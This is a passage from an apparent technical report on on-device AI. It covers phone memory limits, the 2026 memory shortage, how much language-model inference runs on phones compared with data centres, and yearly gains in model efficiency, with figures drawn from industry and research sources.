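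The 6% figure appears to describe networks that run on the CPU, which is how most apps ran them. With Qualcomm's software on the oldest of the three chips, a specialised processor ran the networks 5.7 times as fast as the CPU and 20 times as efficiently. Part of the gain came from using 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which may have made the networks' answers less accurate. Even so, a developer could have gained far more by using the specialised processor in a 2018 phone than by waiting for the 2021 model. Only three apps in the sample shipped networks for Qualcomm's software.

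Almeida and colleagues also estimated what everyday use costs in battery life:

| Task | Average battery use | Share of a 4,000 mAh battery |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting words for a day's messages (275 words) | about 0.1 mAh | 0.003% |
| Recognising sounds for one hour | 0.6–1.0 mAh | 0.02% |
| Separating a person from the background in a one-hour video call | 1,063–1,222 mAh | 27–31% |

The heaviest video network would have used 81% to 96% of the battery in that hour. The choice of network affected battery use much more than the choice of phone, since the three chips used similar amounts of energy for the same task.

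The survey missed encrypted networks, networks that apps download after installation, and private connections to a developer's own servers. It also counted the networks in apps without measuring how often people use them, so a bank-card reader that runs once a year counts as much as a filter that runs every day.

The survey also dated quickly, because its 17 text networks predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about a year after the paper appeared. More recent surveys of apps cover different topics. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) examines how Android developers add language models, either by running them on the phone or by paying for access to a company's model. Paying for access lets an app use a model too large to fit on the phone.

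### Which phones can run the new AI features

Apple and Google now build language models into their phone software, but only for certain phones. Apple Intelligence, launched in 2024, requires an iPhone 15 Pro or a later iPhone. The iPhone 15 Pro has 8 gigabytes of memory, while the standard iPhone 15, released the same day, has 6 gigabytes and does not support Apple Intelligence.

Memory explains the hardware cutoff for Apple Intelligence better than arithmetic speed does. The standard iPhone 15 can't run it, even though its NPU is rated at 17 TOPS. iPads with the older M1 chip can, with an NPU rated at only 11 TOPS but at least 8 gigabytes of memory.

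Google also limited its small model for phones, Gemini Nano, on devices with less memory. The model first appeared in 2023 on the Pixel 8 Pro, which has 12 gigabytes of memory. Google initially withheld it from the ordinary Pixel 8, which has the same chip but 8 gigabytes, then offered it there as an option for developers. The cheaper Pixel 9a of 2025, also with 8 gigabytes, received a smaller version that handles only text.

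These limits are consistent with the calculations in the memory section. Apple's on-device model has about 3 billion parameters, the same as the main example there, and it has to share the phone's memory with the operating system and any open apps.

Neither company publishes the share of the world's phones that qualify, but sales figures allow a rough estimate. Makers shipped 1.27 billion phones in 2025. If phones stay in use for about four years, about 5 billion are in use. Apple ships around 250 million iPhones a year, and nearly all the models it has introduced since September 2024 qualify. Together with the iPhone 15 Pro, that suggests 600 to 700 million qualifying iPhones by the end of 2026.

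The Android phones that qualify are mostly expensive ones. According to MacTech's *Apple's average smartphone DRAM reached almost 10GB in December 2025* (2026), Apple has over 70% of sales among phones costing 600 dollars or more. That leaves at most three other expensive phones for every seven iPhones, or perhaps 300 million over the same period. Together with the iPhones, this makes about a billion phones, or a fifth of those in use. The true share could easily be several points higher or lower, because the lifetime of a phone is a guess and some expensive Android phones do not run Google's model, but only a very large error would bring it near half.

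The people left out are mostly poorer. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an entry-level smartphone costs the poorest fifth of people in developing regions up to 48% of a month's income. The paper also points out that language models handle less common languages better as they get larger, so speakers of those languages need bigger models than English speakers do, yet they tend to have the phones with the least memory.

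### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 the growth of neural networks held back improvements in devices, because data centres bought the memory that phone makers needed. The trend lines don't account for this effect.

The same few companies make memory for phones and for AI chips. One of NVIDIA's Rubin chips carries 288 gigabytes of memory, as much as 34 average phones. Counterpoint Research's *Smartphone OEMs Migrating to Older Budget SoCs to Mitigate DRAM Crisis* reports that memory makers prioritized stacked memory and server memory, which reduced their capacity for consumer devices. According to forecasts by the research firm IDC, described in Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026), supply agreements and AI orders took up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for flash storage by December 2026.

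In August, IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) reported that memory and storage costs had risen by over 300% in a year. Hwang (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports an average DRAM price of 1.9 dollars per gigabit in the third quarter, or about 120 dollars for 8 gigabytes. That average includes expensive server memory, so a phone maker may pay less, but a cost of that order of magnitude shows why cheap phones were affected most.

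Memory and storage made up 59% of the component cost of phones priced under 400 dollars in the first quarter of 2026, up from 32% in the third quarter of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited in *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026). Omdia put the share at 64% for phones under 100 dollars and forecast that shipments of phones under 400 dollars would fall 22% in 2026. Hwang reports a similar rise in Counterpoint's figures for low-end phones, from 20% to 54% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The two firms probably define a cheap phone differently.

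The fall in sales followed. Worldwide shipments in the third quarter were 20% lower than a year earlier, the weakest third quarter since 2012, as Rojas (2026), in *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*, reports from Counterpoint's preliminary data. IDC's December forecast, as Gangwar gives it, shows where the losses are:

| Year | All phones shipped | Under $200 | Share under $200 | $200 and over |
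|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,270 million | 533 million | 42% | 737 million |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1,090 million | 285 million | 26% | 805 million |
| 2027 (forecast) | 953 million | 180 million | 19% | 773 million |

Phones under 200 dollars account for more than the whole decline, partly because some models now cost more and have moved into the next price band. IDC forecasts that the average phone price will rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to 682 dollars.

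### Less memory in the same phone

The average memory in new phones reached a record 8.4 gigabytes in December 2025, up from 7.4 a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025* (2026). This was just before price increases took full effect. Part of the growth came from Apple, which raised the memory of its iPhone 17 Pro models.

In 2026, phone makers stopped adding memory and in some cases removed it. In February, IDC (2026) expected that a phone sold with 12 gigabytes the year before might now come with 8 at the same price. By the second quarter, according to the market research firm TrendForce, 12 gigabytes was becoming the norm for expensive phones and 16 was becoming rarer. Mid-range phones were going back to 8, and entry-level ones were settling at about 4. I-Connect007 reported these findings in *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices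 Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production*, along with TrendForce's forecast that the average would still rise to 8.5 gigabytes.

The average memory of phones sold can rise without any model gaining memory, if low-memory phones make up a smaller share of sales. Suppose phones under 200 dollars have 4 gigabytes and all others have 10. If the cheaper phones' share of sales falls from 42% to 26%, the average rises from 7.5 to 8.4 gigabytes. That increase would not mean that most buyers were getting phones better able to run AI on the device.

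A phone with 12 gigabytes of memory can run a much larger language model than one with 8. If the operating system and apps take 6 gigabytes, the first phone has 6 left, enough for a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. The second has 2 left, enough for a 4-bit model with 3 billion parameters and a short conversation.

Counterpoint found that some makers of cheap phones also saved money by moving to older chips, which work with older types of memory. Others bought reballed memory, meaning memory chips removed from used devices and fitted with new solder for reuse. TrendForce estimates that 3% to 4% of phones in 2026 will contain reballed memory, and 7% to 9% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Reballed Memory May Reach 9% of Smartphone Market in 2027* (2026). Most of these parts hold 4 gigabytes and go into cheap 4G phones.

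The shortage also slows the replacement of old phones. Replacing 5 billion phones would take about four years at 2025 sales, and more than five at the sales IDC forecasts for 2027. IDC does not expect the shortage to ease before the second half of 2028, and it expects new memory factories to serve data centres first.

A comparison of growth rates shows none of this, because the trend lines for chips track the speed of the best products on sale, which kept improving in 2026. A trend line for phone memory would also have looked healthy until the end of 2025. The shortage also complicates the idea that costly data-centre computing will push AI onto phones, because building more data centres to meet demand for tokens raises the price of the memory that a phone would need to run a model itself.

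### Tesla's Hardware 3

Cars stay in use much longer than phones, so their computers have more time to fall behind. Tesla announced in October 2016 that every car it was building had the hardware needed for full self-driving, but the computer in those cars turned out to be too weak. In 2019 the company introduced its own computer, known as Hardware 3, and fitted it free of charge for owners who had paid for the self-driving package. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the cars now needed only better software.

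Hardware 3 has two chips, each rated at about 72 TOPS, which was a lot for a car in 2019. Each chip can read its main memory at about 68 gigabytes per second, only slightly faster than an iPhone from 2024. If a chip had to read all of a network's weights for each camera frame, at 36 frames a second, the weights could take up at most 1.9 gigabytes.

Tesla's networks then grew. Version 12 of its driving software, which reached most customers in 2024, replaced much of the hand-written code with a large network that turns camera images into steering and braking. Tesla had been putting a faster computer, Hardware 4, in new cars since 2023. Version 13, released in late 2024, ran only on that computer. It used the cameras' full resolution and could start from a parked position, reverse, and park at the destination. Owners of Hardware 3 cars instead received version 12.6, which had a smaller network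 and lacked those abilities.

The difference widened in October 2025, when Tesla released version 14 for Hardware 4. Musk had said its network would have about ten times as many parameters. That month, Tesla's engineers said they planned to release a reduced edition, version 14 Lite, for Hardware 3 in 2026.

Musk had already withdrawn the original promise. On an investor call in January 2025, he said Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers of customers who had bought the self-driving package, and that the work would be painful and difficult.

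Tesla has not published the sizes of its networks, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem is memory and how much is arithmetic. Hardware 3 still runs the 2019 networks as well as it ever did. It fell short because Tesla kept improving the product by making the network larger, which owners could not have predicted from a specification sheet. Tesla can replace the computer and keep the rest of the car, but phone makers install memory permanently, so an owner who needs more has to buy a new phone.

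## How much AI inference has moved onto devices

The argument that phones face a compute gap depends on inference moving from data centres to devices. Apple and Google now ship language models in their phone software, and small models can answer many of the questions people ask chatbots, but these facts don't show how much inference runs on devices. Rough arithmetic suggests that devices do only a small part of all language model inference.

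### Four reasons to run a network on the device

The Edge AI and Vision Alliance gives the four usual reasons for running a language model locally: shorter delays, privacy, lower costs for the provider, and working without a connection. The evidence for them is uneven.

A round trip to a data centre adds hundreds of milliseconds, which matters for live dictation or a moving robot but much less for a long written answer, because the phone is slow. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model took an average of 37 seconds per question on an iPhone 16 Pro and 2.5 seconds on a workstation GPU. Even with half a second of network delay, a server would answer far sooner.

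Privacy is hard to measure. Data that never leaves the phone can't leak from a server. But Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute servers to keep no copy of a request after answering it, and it lets outside researchers check this. If the design works as Apple describes, privacy is a weaker reason to avoid the data centre. *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) cites a commissioned scorecard that ranks Google's phone first for privacy among five models, but the scorecard compares built-in features and does not measure leaks.

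Most of the published cost savings come from using smaller models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million questions, in which a program called a router sent easy questions to small models and hard ones to a large model. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time cut costs by 59%. The prices came from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models that run in data centres, so a provider could save as much without using anyone's phone. Moving the small model to a phone would also spare the provider the cost of running it, but would use the phone's battery.

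Working offline is more useful the more often the connection fails. *Intra-DP* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2025) measured wireless bandwidth for robots driving through a laboratory and a campus garden. It averaged 93 megabits per second indoors and 73 outdoors, where it occasionally dropped to almost zero. Such drops are a serious problem for a robot that steers by camera but a minor one for someone who wants an email rewritten.

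### Apple's phones and servers

Apple developed its 2026 family of five models in collaboration with Google, and two of them run on the device. The smaller one, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters, about the same as its predecessor. Apple (2025) trained that predecessor to work with 2-bit weights, which would take up about 0.75 gigabytes.

The larger on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. At 4 bits per parameter it would occupy 10 gigabytes, so Apple keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only the experts that a request needs. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model selects experts for every token, but flash storage is too slow for that, so Apple's model selects them once per prompt and changes them only occasionally while generating text.

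If a prompt needs 1 gigabyte of new experts and the storage delivers 8 gigabytes per second, loading them takes an eighth of a second. Over a 100-token answer, that averages 1.25 milliseconds per token, compared with 125 milliseconds if the phone had to load a gigabyte for every token. Apple uses the model for dictation and for more natural synthetic voices. According to The Decoder, it runs only on devices with at least 12 gigabytes of memory, and other devices get many features only through the servers.

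Of the three server models, one handles general requests and another generates images, and both run on Apple's chips. The third and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and operating other software. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres.

App developers can use both an on-device model and a server model. Apple (2026) explained the differences in a talk for developers:

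| | On the device | On Apple's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Not needed | Needed |
| Requests | No limit | Daily limit for each user |
| Text the model can handle at once | 4,096 tokens, or 8,192 on newer devices | 32,768 tokens |
| Reasoning before it answers | No | Yes, at three levels |

For Apple's own features, the phone's software determines where a request goes. In late 2025, Apple wrote that a model on the device assessed whether the phone could complete the task and, if not, sent the relevant data to the servers. By 14 September 2026, Apple had removed that description from its privacy page and wrote only that the phone may send tasks that need more computing power than it has. Phones still identify priority notifications on the device.

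At least one task has moved from devices to servers. When Apple announced its picture generator, Image Playground, in 2024, it promised that the device would create all the images. The phone now sends the user's description to a server, which makes the picture.

In other companies' apps, the developer chooses between the on-device model and the server model, and switching takes one line of code. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) demonstrates this with an app for craft projects. The on-device model records the type, colours and materials of some origami from a photo. The app then passes the whole conversation to the server model, which suggests new projects.

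### Google's phones and servers

*Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) describes two sizes of the newest Gemini Nano, E2B and E4B, which work roughly like models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. E2B is three times as fast as E4B, which is meant for harder tasks. Both handle text, images and sound. The suggested uses are small tasks, such as checking whether a comment breaks a forum's rules, reading handwriting, or working out when a reminder should go off.

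An app that calls Gemini Nano through a programming interface must first check whether the phone has the model. For phones without it, the developer has to provide an alternative, such as a model in a data centre.

Android Authority's *The Tensor G6's new TPU is secretly the best Pixel 11 upgrade* (2026) sorts the features of Google's latest phone by where they run. The phone itself transcribes speech, summarises text and recordings, suggests replies, and searches the owner's messages and contacts for information that might be useful at that moment. Several of the best-known features still depend on Google's data centres, which generate images, improve low-light video and do part of the work for Gemini Intelligence, the phone's main assistant features.

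Google's own best-case figures suggest that better models are expanding what phones can do at least as much as better chips are. Boone and Rathi write that the Pixel 11 processes on-device AI tasks up to 3.5 times as fast as the previous model, although its NPU has only 50% more computing power. Chou and Chang claim that the new generation of Gemini Nano is up to 4 times as fast as earlier versions and uses up to 60% less battery.

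### Splitting one network between device and server

Apple and Google send a request either to a model on the device or to one on a server. Engineers can also split a single network, so that the device runs the early layers and a server runs the rest. This is most attractive for cameras, because pictures are large and some middle layers of an image network produce much less data than the picture contains.

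An uncompressed image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is about 150 kilobytes. Sending it takes about 16 milliseconds over the outdoor link that Sun and colleagues measured. Over a link of 35 megabits per second, it takes 34 milliseconds, which is more than the 30 milliseconds per frame that they give as the limit for smooth video. A device can send less data if it runs the first few layers of the network itself and sends their output instead of the image.

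When a network is split in the usual way, the device computes its layers, sends the result and then waits. In the researchers' tests, sending the data took about half of the total time. Waiting wasted about 40% of the energy, because the device's processors and memory draw power even when idle. The radio used only 1.5% of the energy.

Intra-DP, built by Sun and colleagues, overlaps these steps. Each output of a convolution depends on only a small patch of the picture, so the server can start on the patches that have arrived while the device computes others. Before use, Intra-DP times every operation on both machines and finds the best way to split the work at each connection speed. While running, it monitors the speed and switches plans as it changes.

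The researchers tested Intra-DP on a robot with an Nvidia Jetson board and a server with a desktop GPU. Compared with the best existing methods, it cut the time per picture by up to 50% and the energy by up to 75%, with no loss of accuracy, though typical gains are smaller. Sharing every layer between the two machines took 45 to 144 times as long as running the whole network on the robot, because the machines had to combine their results after each layer.

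Splitting a chatbot's model by layers between phone and cloud makes little sense. The text of one token is about four bytes, while a layer of Llama 3.2-3B passes on 3,072 numbers per token, or about 6 kilobytes at 16 bits. The split would multiply the data sent by more than a thousand, and during decode the phone would need a round trip for every token. Systems for language models therefore tend to combine two whole models. In Minions, a system described by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, a small model on the device does the light processing and a frontier model in the cloud does the high-level reasoning.

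### Estimating the share

None of the Apple and Google documents above gives the share of requests that phones handle themselves. Apple lets users export a list of the requests that left their device, but the list omits tasks the phone completed by itself.

Google reported that over 140 million devices had Gemini Nano in April 2026 (McCullough, 2026, *Gemma 4*), which is about 3% of the phones in use. Adding the 600 to 700 million iPhones estimated in the previous section gives roughly 750 to 850 million phones with a built-in language model. This total includes phones whose owners never use the model.

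Even if there are a billion such phones, they probably produce well below a tenth of the world's language model output. The estimate of world token use discussed earlier was about 5 billion tokens per second, of which perhaps 560 million were output. To match that output, each phone would have to generate about 48,000 tokens a day. To reach a tenth of it, each would have to generate 4,800 tokens, or about 3,600 words, a day. Notification summaries and suggested replies probably come to far less than that for most owners.

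Comparing chips leads to the same conclusion. A billion phones with NPUs rated at 35 TOPS, like the iPhone 16 Pro's, would have about the same rated 8-bit speed as 18 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s for data centres by the end of 2025. The rated speeds are similar, but data-centre chips can serve many users at once, around the clock, while a phone works only when its owner needs something. If every phone ran its NPU for one minute a day, the total would equal about 12,000 H100s running all day.

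Only Google's figure in these calculations is a count. The number of iPhones, the world's token volume and the data-centre total are estimates, and the minute a day is an assumption. The conclusion could still hold with large errors in any of them.

It applies only to language models. Networks for photographs, speech and typing have run on phones for years, including on the billion devices that Facebook's apps reached in 2018. Devices might well account for most inference if every run of every network counted, but these older uses did not recently move out of data centres.

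Data centres also show no sign of losing work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, though training and research account for part of the increase. OpenAI forecasts internally that its data-centre capacity will rise from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. Devices could be handling more requests each year while their share of the total falls.

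### How many questions local models can answer

*Intelligence per Watt* examines how much inference could move onto devices, rather than how much already has. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran about a million questions through more than 20 openly available models. They defined a model as local if it uses at most 20 billion parameters per token. Half the questions came from WildChat, a collection of prompts people sent to ChatGPT. Nearly all the rest came from a set of reasoning problems in fields such as mathematics and physics, and about 4% from two knowledge tests.

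For 88.7% of the questions, at least one local model gave an acceptable answer. Reaching that figure would take a router that always chose the right model. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.3% acceptably. It uses fewer than 20 billion parameters per token but has about 120 billion in total, which take up about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits. The researchers ran it on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory.

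The results on an iPhone 16 Pro were much lower. Qwen3-4B, the best 4-bit model tested on it, answered 38% of a sample of the questions correctly. The phone drew 9.5 watts for 37 seconds per question, using about 350 joules, or roughly 0.6% of a typical phone battery.

The best local model of 2023 succeeded on 23.2% of the questions, the best of 2024 on 48.7%, and the best of 2025 on 71.3%. The 2023 figure may be too low, though. The researchers list that year's model as Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1, the name of the version not trained to follow instructions. If they used that version, it would have done badly on chat questions for reasons unrelated to its size.

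The study's own measure divides a model's success rate by the power it draws:

intelligence per watt = share of questions answered correctly ÷ average power in watts

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, combining a 3.1-fold gain from better answers with a 1.7-fold gain from lower power. The measure ignores time, so it favours slow devices. The iPhone scored about 7 times as high as a Mac running the same model, but took more than 10 times as long. Its accuracy per joule, which accounts for time, was only twice the Mac's.

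Batching, or processing many questions at once, gives data centres a further advantage. One of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips running GPT-OSS-120B gave 1.6 times as many correct answers per joule as the Mac when it handled one question at a time, and 31 times as many when it handled 64 at once. Saad-Falcon and colleagues still report that sending easy questions to local models would cut energy use by 64% compared with sending everything to a large model in the cloud. They attribute most of that saving to the use of smaller models. A provider that ran the same small models in a data centre, in large batches, would save even more.

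### Problems with the grading

For the chat questions, another language model compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and the local model succeeded if it won or tied. Qwen3-235B was a strong model at the time, but it scored 71.8% on the study's reasoning tests, against 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5, so matching it is easier than matching the best cloud chatbots. The paper identifies the judge as GPT-4o in one place and Qwen3-235B in another. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it was comparing other models' answers with its own.

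Counting a question as answered correctly if any of 20 models gets it right inflates the result on multiple-choice tests. On one knowledge test with ten options per question, at least one of 20 models guessing randomly and independently would be right 88% of the time. Real models do much better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual inflation is smaller. The researchers cite selection from a large pool to explain why the local models together beat the three best cloud models on some tests.

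The paper also gives two different figures for the share of reasoning problems that at least one local model solved, 88.3% in one place and 63.0% in another. With the lower figure, the average over chat and reasoning questions is 80.7% instead of 88.7%. The difference between chat and reasoning results is largest in technical fields. In architecture and engineering, local models succeeded on about 99% of chat questions but about 41% of reasoning problems.

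The choice of questions also favours small models. The researchers removed questions longer than 32,000 characters and non-English chat prompts, and they tested single questions instead of conversations. Nearly half of the chat prompts concerned the arts, entertainment and media. The study provides good evidence that local models can handle much everyday chat, but little evidence about how they handle the long tasks that now drive demand for computation.

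### Agents and the rationing of cloud capacity

AI agents pull inference towards data centres because their prompts can be very long. A phone would take almost a minute and a half to read a 128,000-token prompt at the fastest prefill speed reported above, 1,464 tokens per second, even with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. That prompt is also 16 times as long as the longest that Apple's on-device model can handle on newer phones.

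A desktop computer performs better. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran one model, MiniMax-M2.5, on a Mac and on a server with eight H100s, using the same 245 multi-step tasks. The Mac solved almost as many as the server, for example 37.5% of command-line tasks against 39.7%, but it took about 11 times as long and used two to three times as much energy. Few people would wait that long for an agent if a faster one were available.

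In 2026, however, the cloud began to run short of capacity. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in late March, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude used up their five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic cut quotas at peak hours and stopped some outside agent programs from using flat-rate subscriptions. In May, Epoch AI found that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year.

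Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, told Scientific American that fixed-price subscriptions work for email because a heavy user costs little more than a light one, but someone who uses a chatbot ten times as much costs its provider about ten times as much. Providers have begun steering users to smaller models. ChatGPT's default mode picks a model for each question, and Anthropic made a smaller model its default.

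This rationing pushes simple tasks towards small models, but those models mostly run in the same data centres. Anthropic also responded by agreeing to pay xAI up to 15 billion dollars a year to rent computing power, including an entire data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s.

Apple's limits on its server model give developers a more direct incentive to run AI on the phone. The server model is free only to developers whose apps have fewer than 2 million downloads, and each user has a daily quota. The on-device model has no quota. Once an app passes the download limit, its developer must either use the on-device model or pay another company for every token.

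## How much less computation the same ability needs each year

The trend lines for models follow the largest or most accurate networks of each year, but phone owners care about how well the networks that fit on their phones work. If developers can get the same ability from a smaller network each year, the growth of the largest networks may hardly affect phone owners. This is the main objection to the speed-gap argument. Several groups have tested it by holding ability fixed and estimating how fast the computation, price or number of parameters falls. Most of their central estimates are reductions of between 1.7-fold and 11-fold a year.

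### Training computation for the same ability

The first estimates covered image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an OpenAI paper, estimated that better methods cut the computation needed to train a network to a fixed ability 25-fold between 2012 and 2018, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a study of whether AI could speed up its own development, cites a faster estimate, that the computation needed for a given ImageNet score halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year.

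Language models are harder to track because they outgrow tests within a year or two, and two models that both score 100% look equally good. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index. They gave each model an ability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, then found the values that best fit 1,324 known scores:

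score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the tests, the scale can compare two models that have no test in common.

The researchers then related ability to training computation F:

C = k × ln F + b

The constant k is how much ability a developer gains from more computation with the same data and methods, and b is the quality of the data and methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share data and methods and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for the same ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

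The estimate is very sensitive to k. The first Llama generation alone gives a 5-fold fall, the second gives 4-fold and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a rate above that range. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, because the larger model's computation would be missing from the total. Many phone-sized models, including Llama 3.2-1B and 3B, are distilled. The sixfold figure also predates November 2026, when Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian statistical model, according to its *Our latest work*.

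### The price of the same score

A phone only runs finished models, so the cost of inference is a better guide than training computation. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices that companies charged for running models from April 2024 to late 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on a test, which gives the cost of the whole test. This matters because reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, can be cheap per token and expensive per answer. They then fitted

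ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

where s is the score as a fraction and t is the date. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score.

Their largest sample was GPQA Diamond, a test of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, with 138 prices for 93 models. Among models that no earlier model beat on both price and score, the price of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Across all models, it fell about half as fast. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, they had only 21 prices, and the uncertainty range included no progress at all.

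Part of any price cut comes from competition or cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so profit margins should be thin. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices to remove the effect of cheaper chips, which left a reduction of about 3-fold per year. Tadepalli combined a version of this estimate with three estimates from training and got 2.5-fold per year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

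A 3-fold reduction is large compared with the trends in phone hardware. If the memory traffic for a fixed task falls as fast as its computation, and phone memory bandwidth grows 10% a year, the time a phone needs for the task falls by a factor of about 3.3 each year. The ratio of demand growth to hardware growth is then about 0.3, compared with the earlier figures of 3.1 for frontier training and about 1 for large open language models.

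The computation needed may fall more slowly for phones, though. The price of reaching the highest GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, but the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold, and small models had usually scored in the low group. Data centres also save money by serving many users in one batch, which a phone cannot do.

### Ability per parameter

Because memory limits language models on phones, the number of parameters is the most useful quantity to measure for a device. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured ability per parameter in three steps:

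1. They trained a family of small reference networks, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted how prediction error falls with more parameters and more text.
2. They fitted how prediction error translates into scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.
3. For each of 29 open models, they worked backwards from its score to the number of parameters a reference network would need to match it. Dividing this by the model's real number of parameters gives its "density".

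A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference network has a density of 3. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. On the trend line through the best model at each date, density doubled every 3.3 months. The published version of the study covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*. At that rate, density grows almost 11-fold a year.

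This rate is probably too fast for ability in general. The five tests are public, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers' training data may contain the questions. Xiao and colleagues also build the MiniCPM models, one of which was among the densest, and they trained their reference networks on MiniCPM's text. The trend line follows only the models that set a record for density.

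Newer models do not store more facts per parameter than older ones, according to Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Li wrote 1,400 questions, at seven levels of obscurity, about facts such as the year in which a little-known institution opened. A model cannot work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them. Li cites estimates that a network can store 2 to 3.6 bits of facts per parameter. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size alone explained 91% of the variation in scores. Among 100 models with known release dates, the score at a given size rose by 0.0013 a month, compared with the 0.0129 predicted by the Densing Law. The measured rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

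A 3-billion-parameter model from 2026 therefore reasons much better than one from 2023 but stores about as many obscure facts. A phone can look facts up instead, and Li cites research showing that this succeeds on obscure facts that a model fails to recall. Looking facts up requires a connection or a stored database, and it lengthens the prompt.

### Where the savings come from

Quantisation gives the most predictable saving. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts memory use and the bytes read per token to a quarter, but leaves the FLOPs unchanged. Developers can do this only once, and going from 4 bits to 2 only halves memory use and bytes read again. If a network holds 3.6 bits of facts per parameter, storing each parameter in 2 bits must lose some of those facts.

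Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Removing half the weights, scattered throughout a 4-bit model, means the software must also record which ones remain. A simple map of them takes at least one bit per position. The model then needs an average of 3 bits per original weight instead of 4, so pruning saves a quarter of the memory traffic, not half. At 16 bits the same pruning would save 44%, so pruning and quantisation together save less than their separate savings suggest. If the chip stores all the weights and only skips multiplications by zero, it saves FLOPs but no memory traffic, which hardly helps a chatbot on a phone. Removing whole layers or channels reduces both but usually lowers accuracy more.

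Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, can raise a network's ability without changing its size. In the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of gaming hardware with the frontier, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version distilled from its R1 reasoning model, and that version scored 62%. The distilled model needs the same memory and the same computation per token, but it writes out its reasoning, so each answer takes many more tokens.

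Pruning and distillation do not always produce good small models. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with the larger ones they came from, and only Google's Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its parent. They suspect that developers did not train the others for long enough. A lower density can still be worth accepting on a phone. Llama 3.2-3B, for example, fits in memory where its 8-billion-parameter parent often does not.

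The mixture-of-experts design reduces computation per token by using only some of a model's parameters for each one. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models from April 2025, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, which uses only 3 billion per token, scored 62% on GPQA. The ordinary 14-billion-parameter model scored 60%, and the ordinary 32-billion one scored 66.8%. The mixture-of-experts model reads about a tenth as many weights per token as the 32-billion model but takes up almost as much memory. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's total size predicts its factual knowledge better than the size of the part it uses, so the parameters left unused for a given token still contribute to the model's ability.

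Better and more plentiful training data accounts for much of the rest, and Xiao and colleagues consider it the main cause of rising density. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which it also cleaned more carefully. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models use 20 times the optimum estimated in an influential 2022 analysis.

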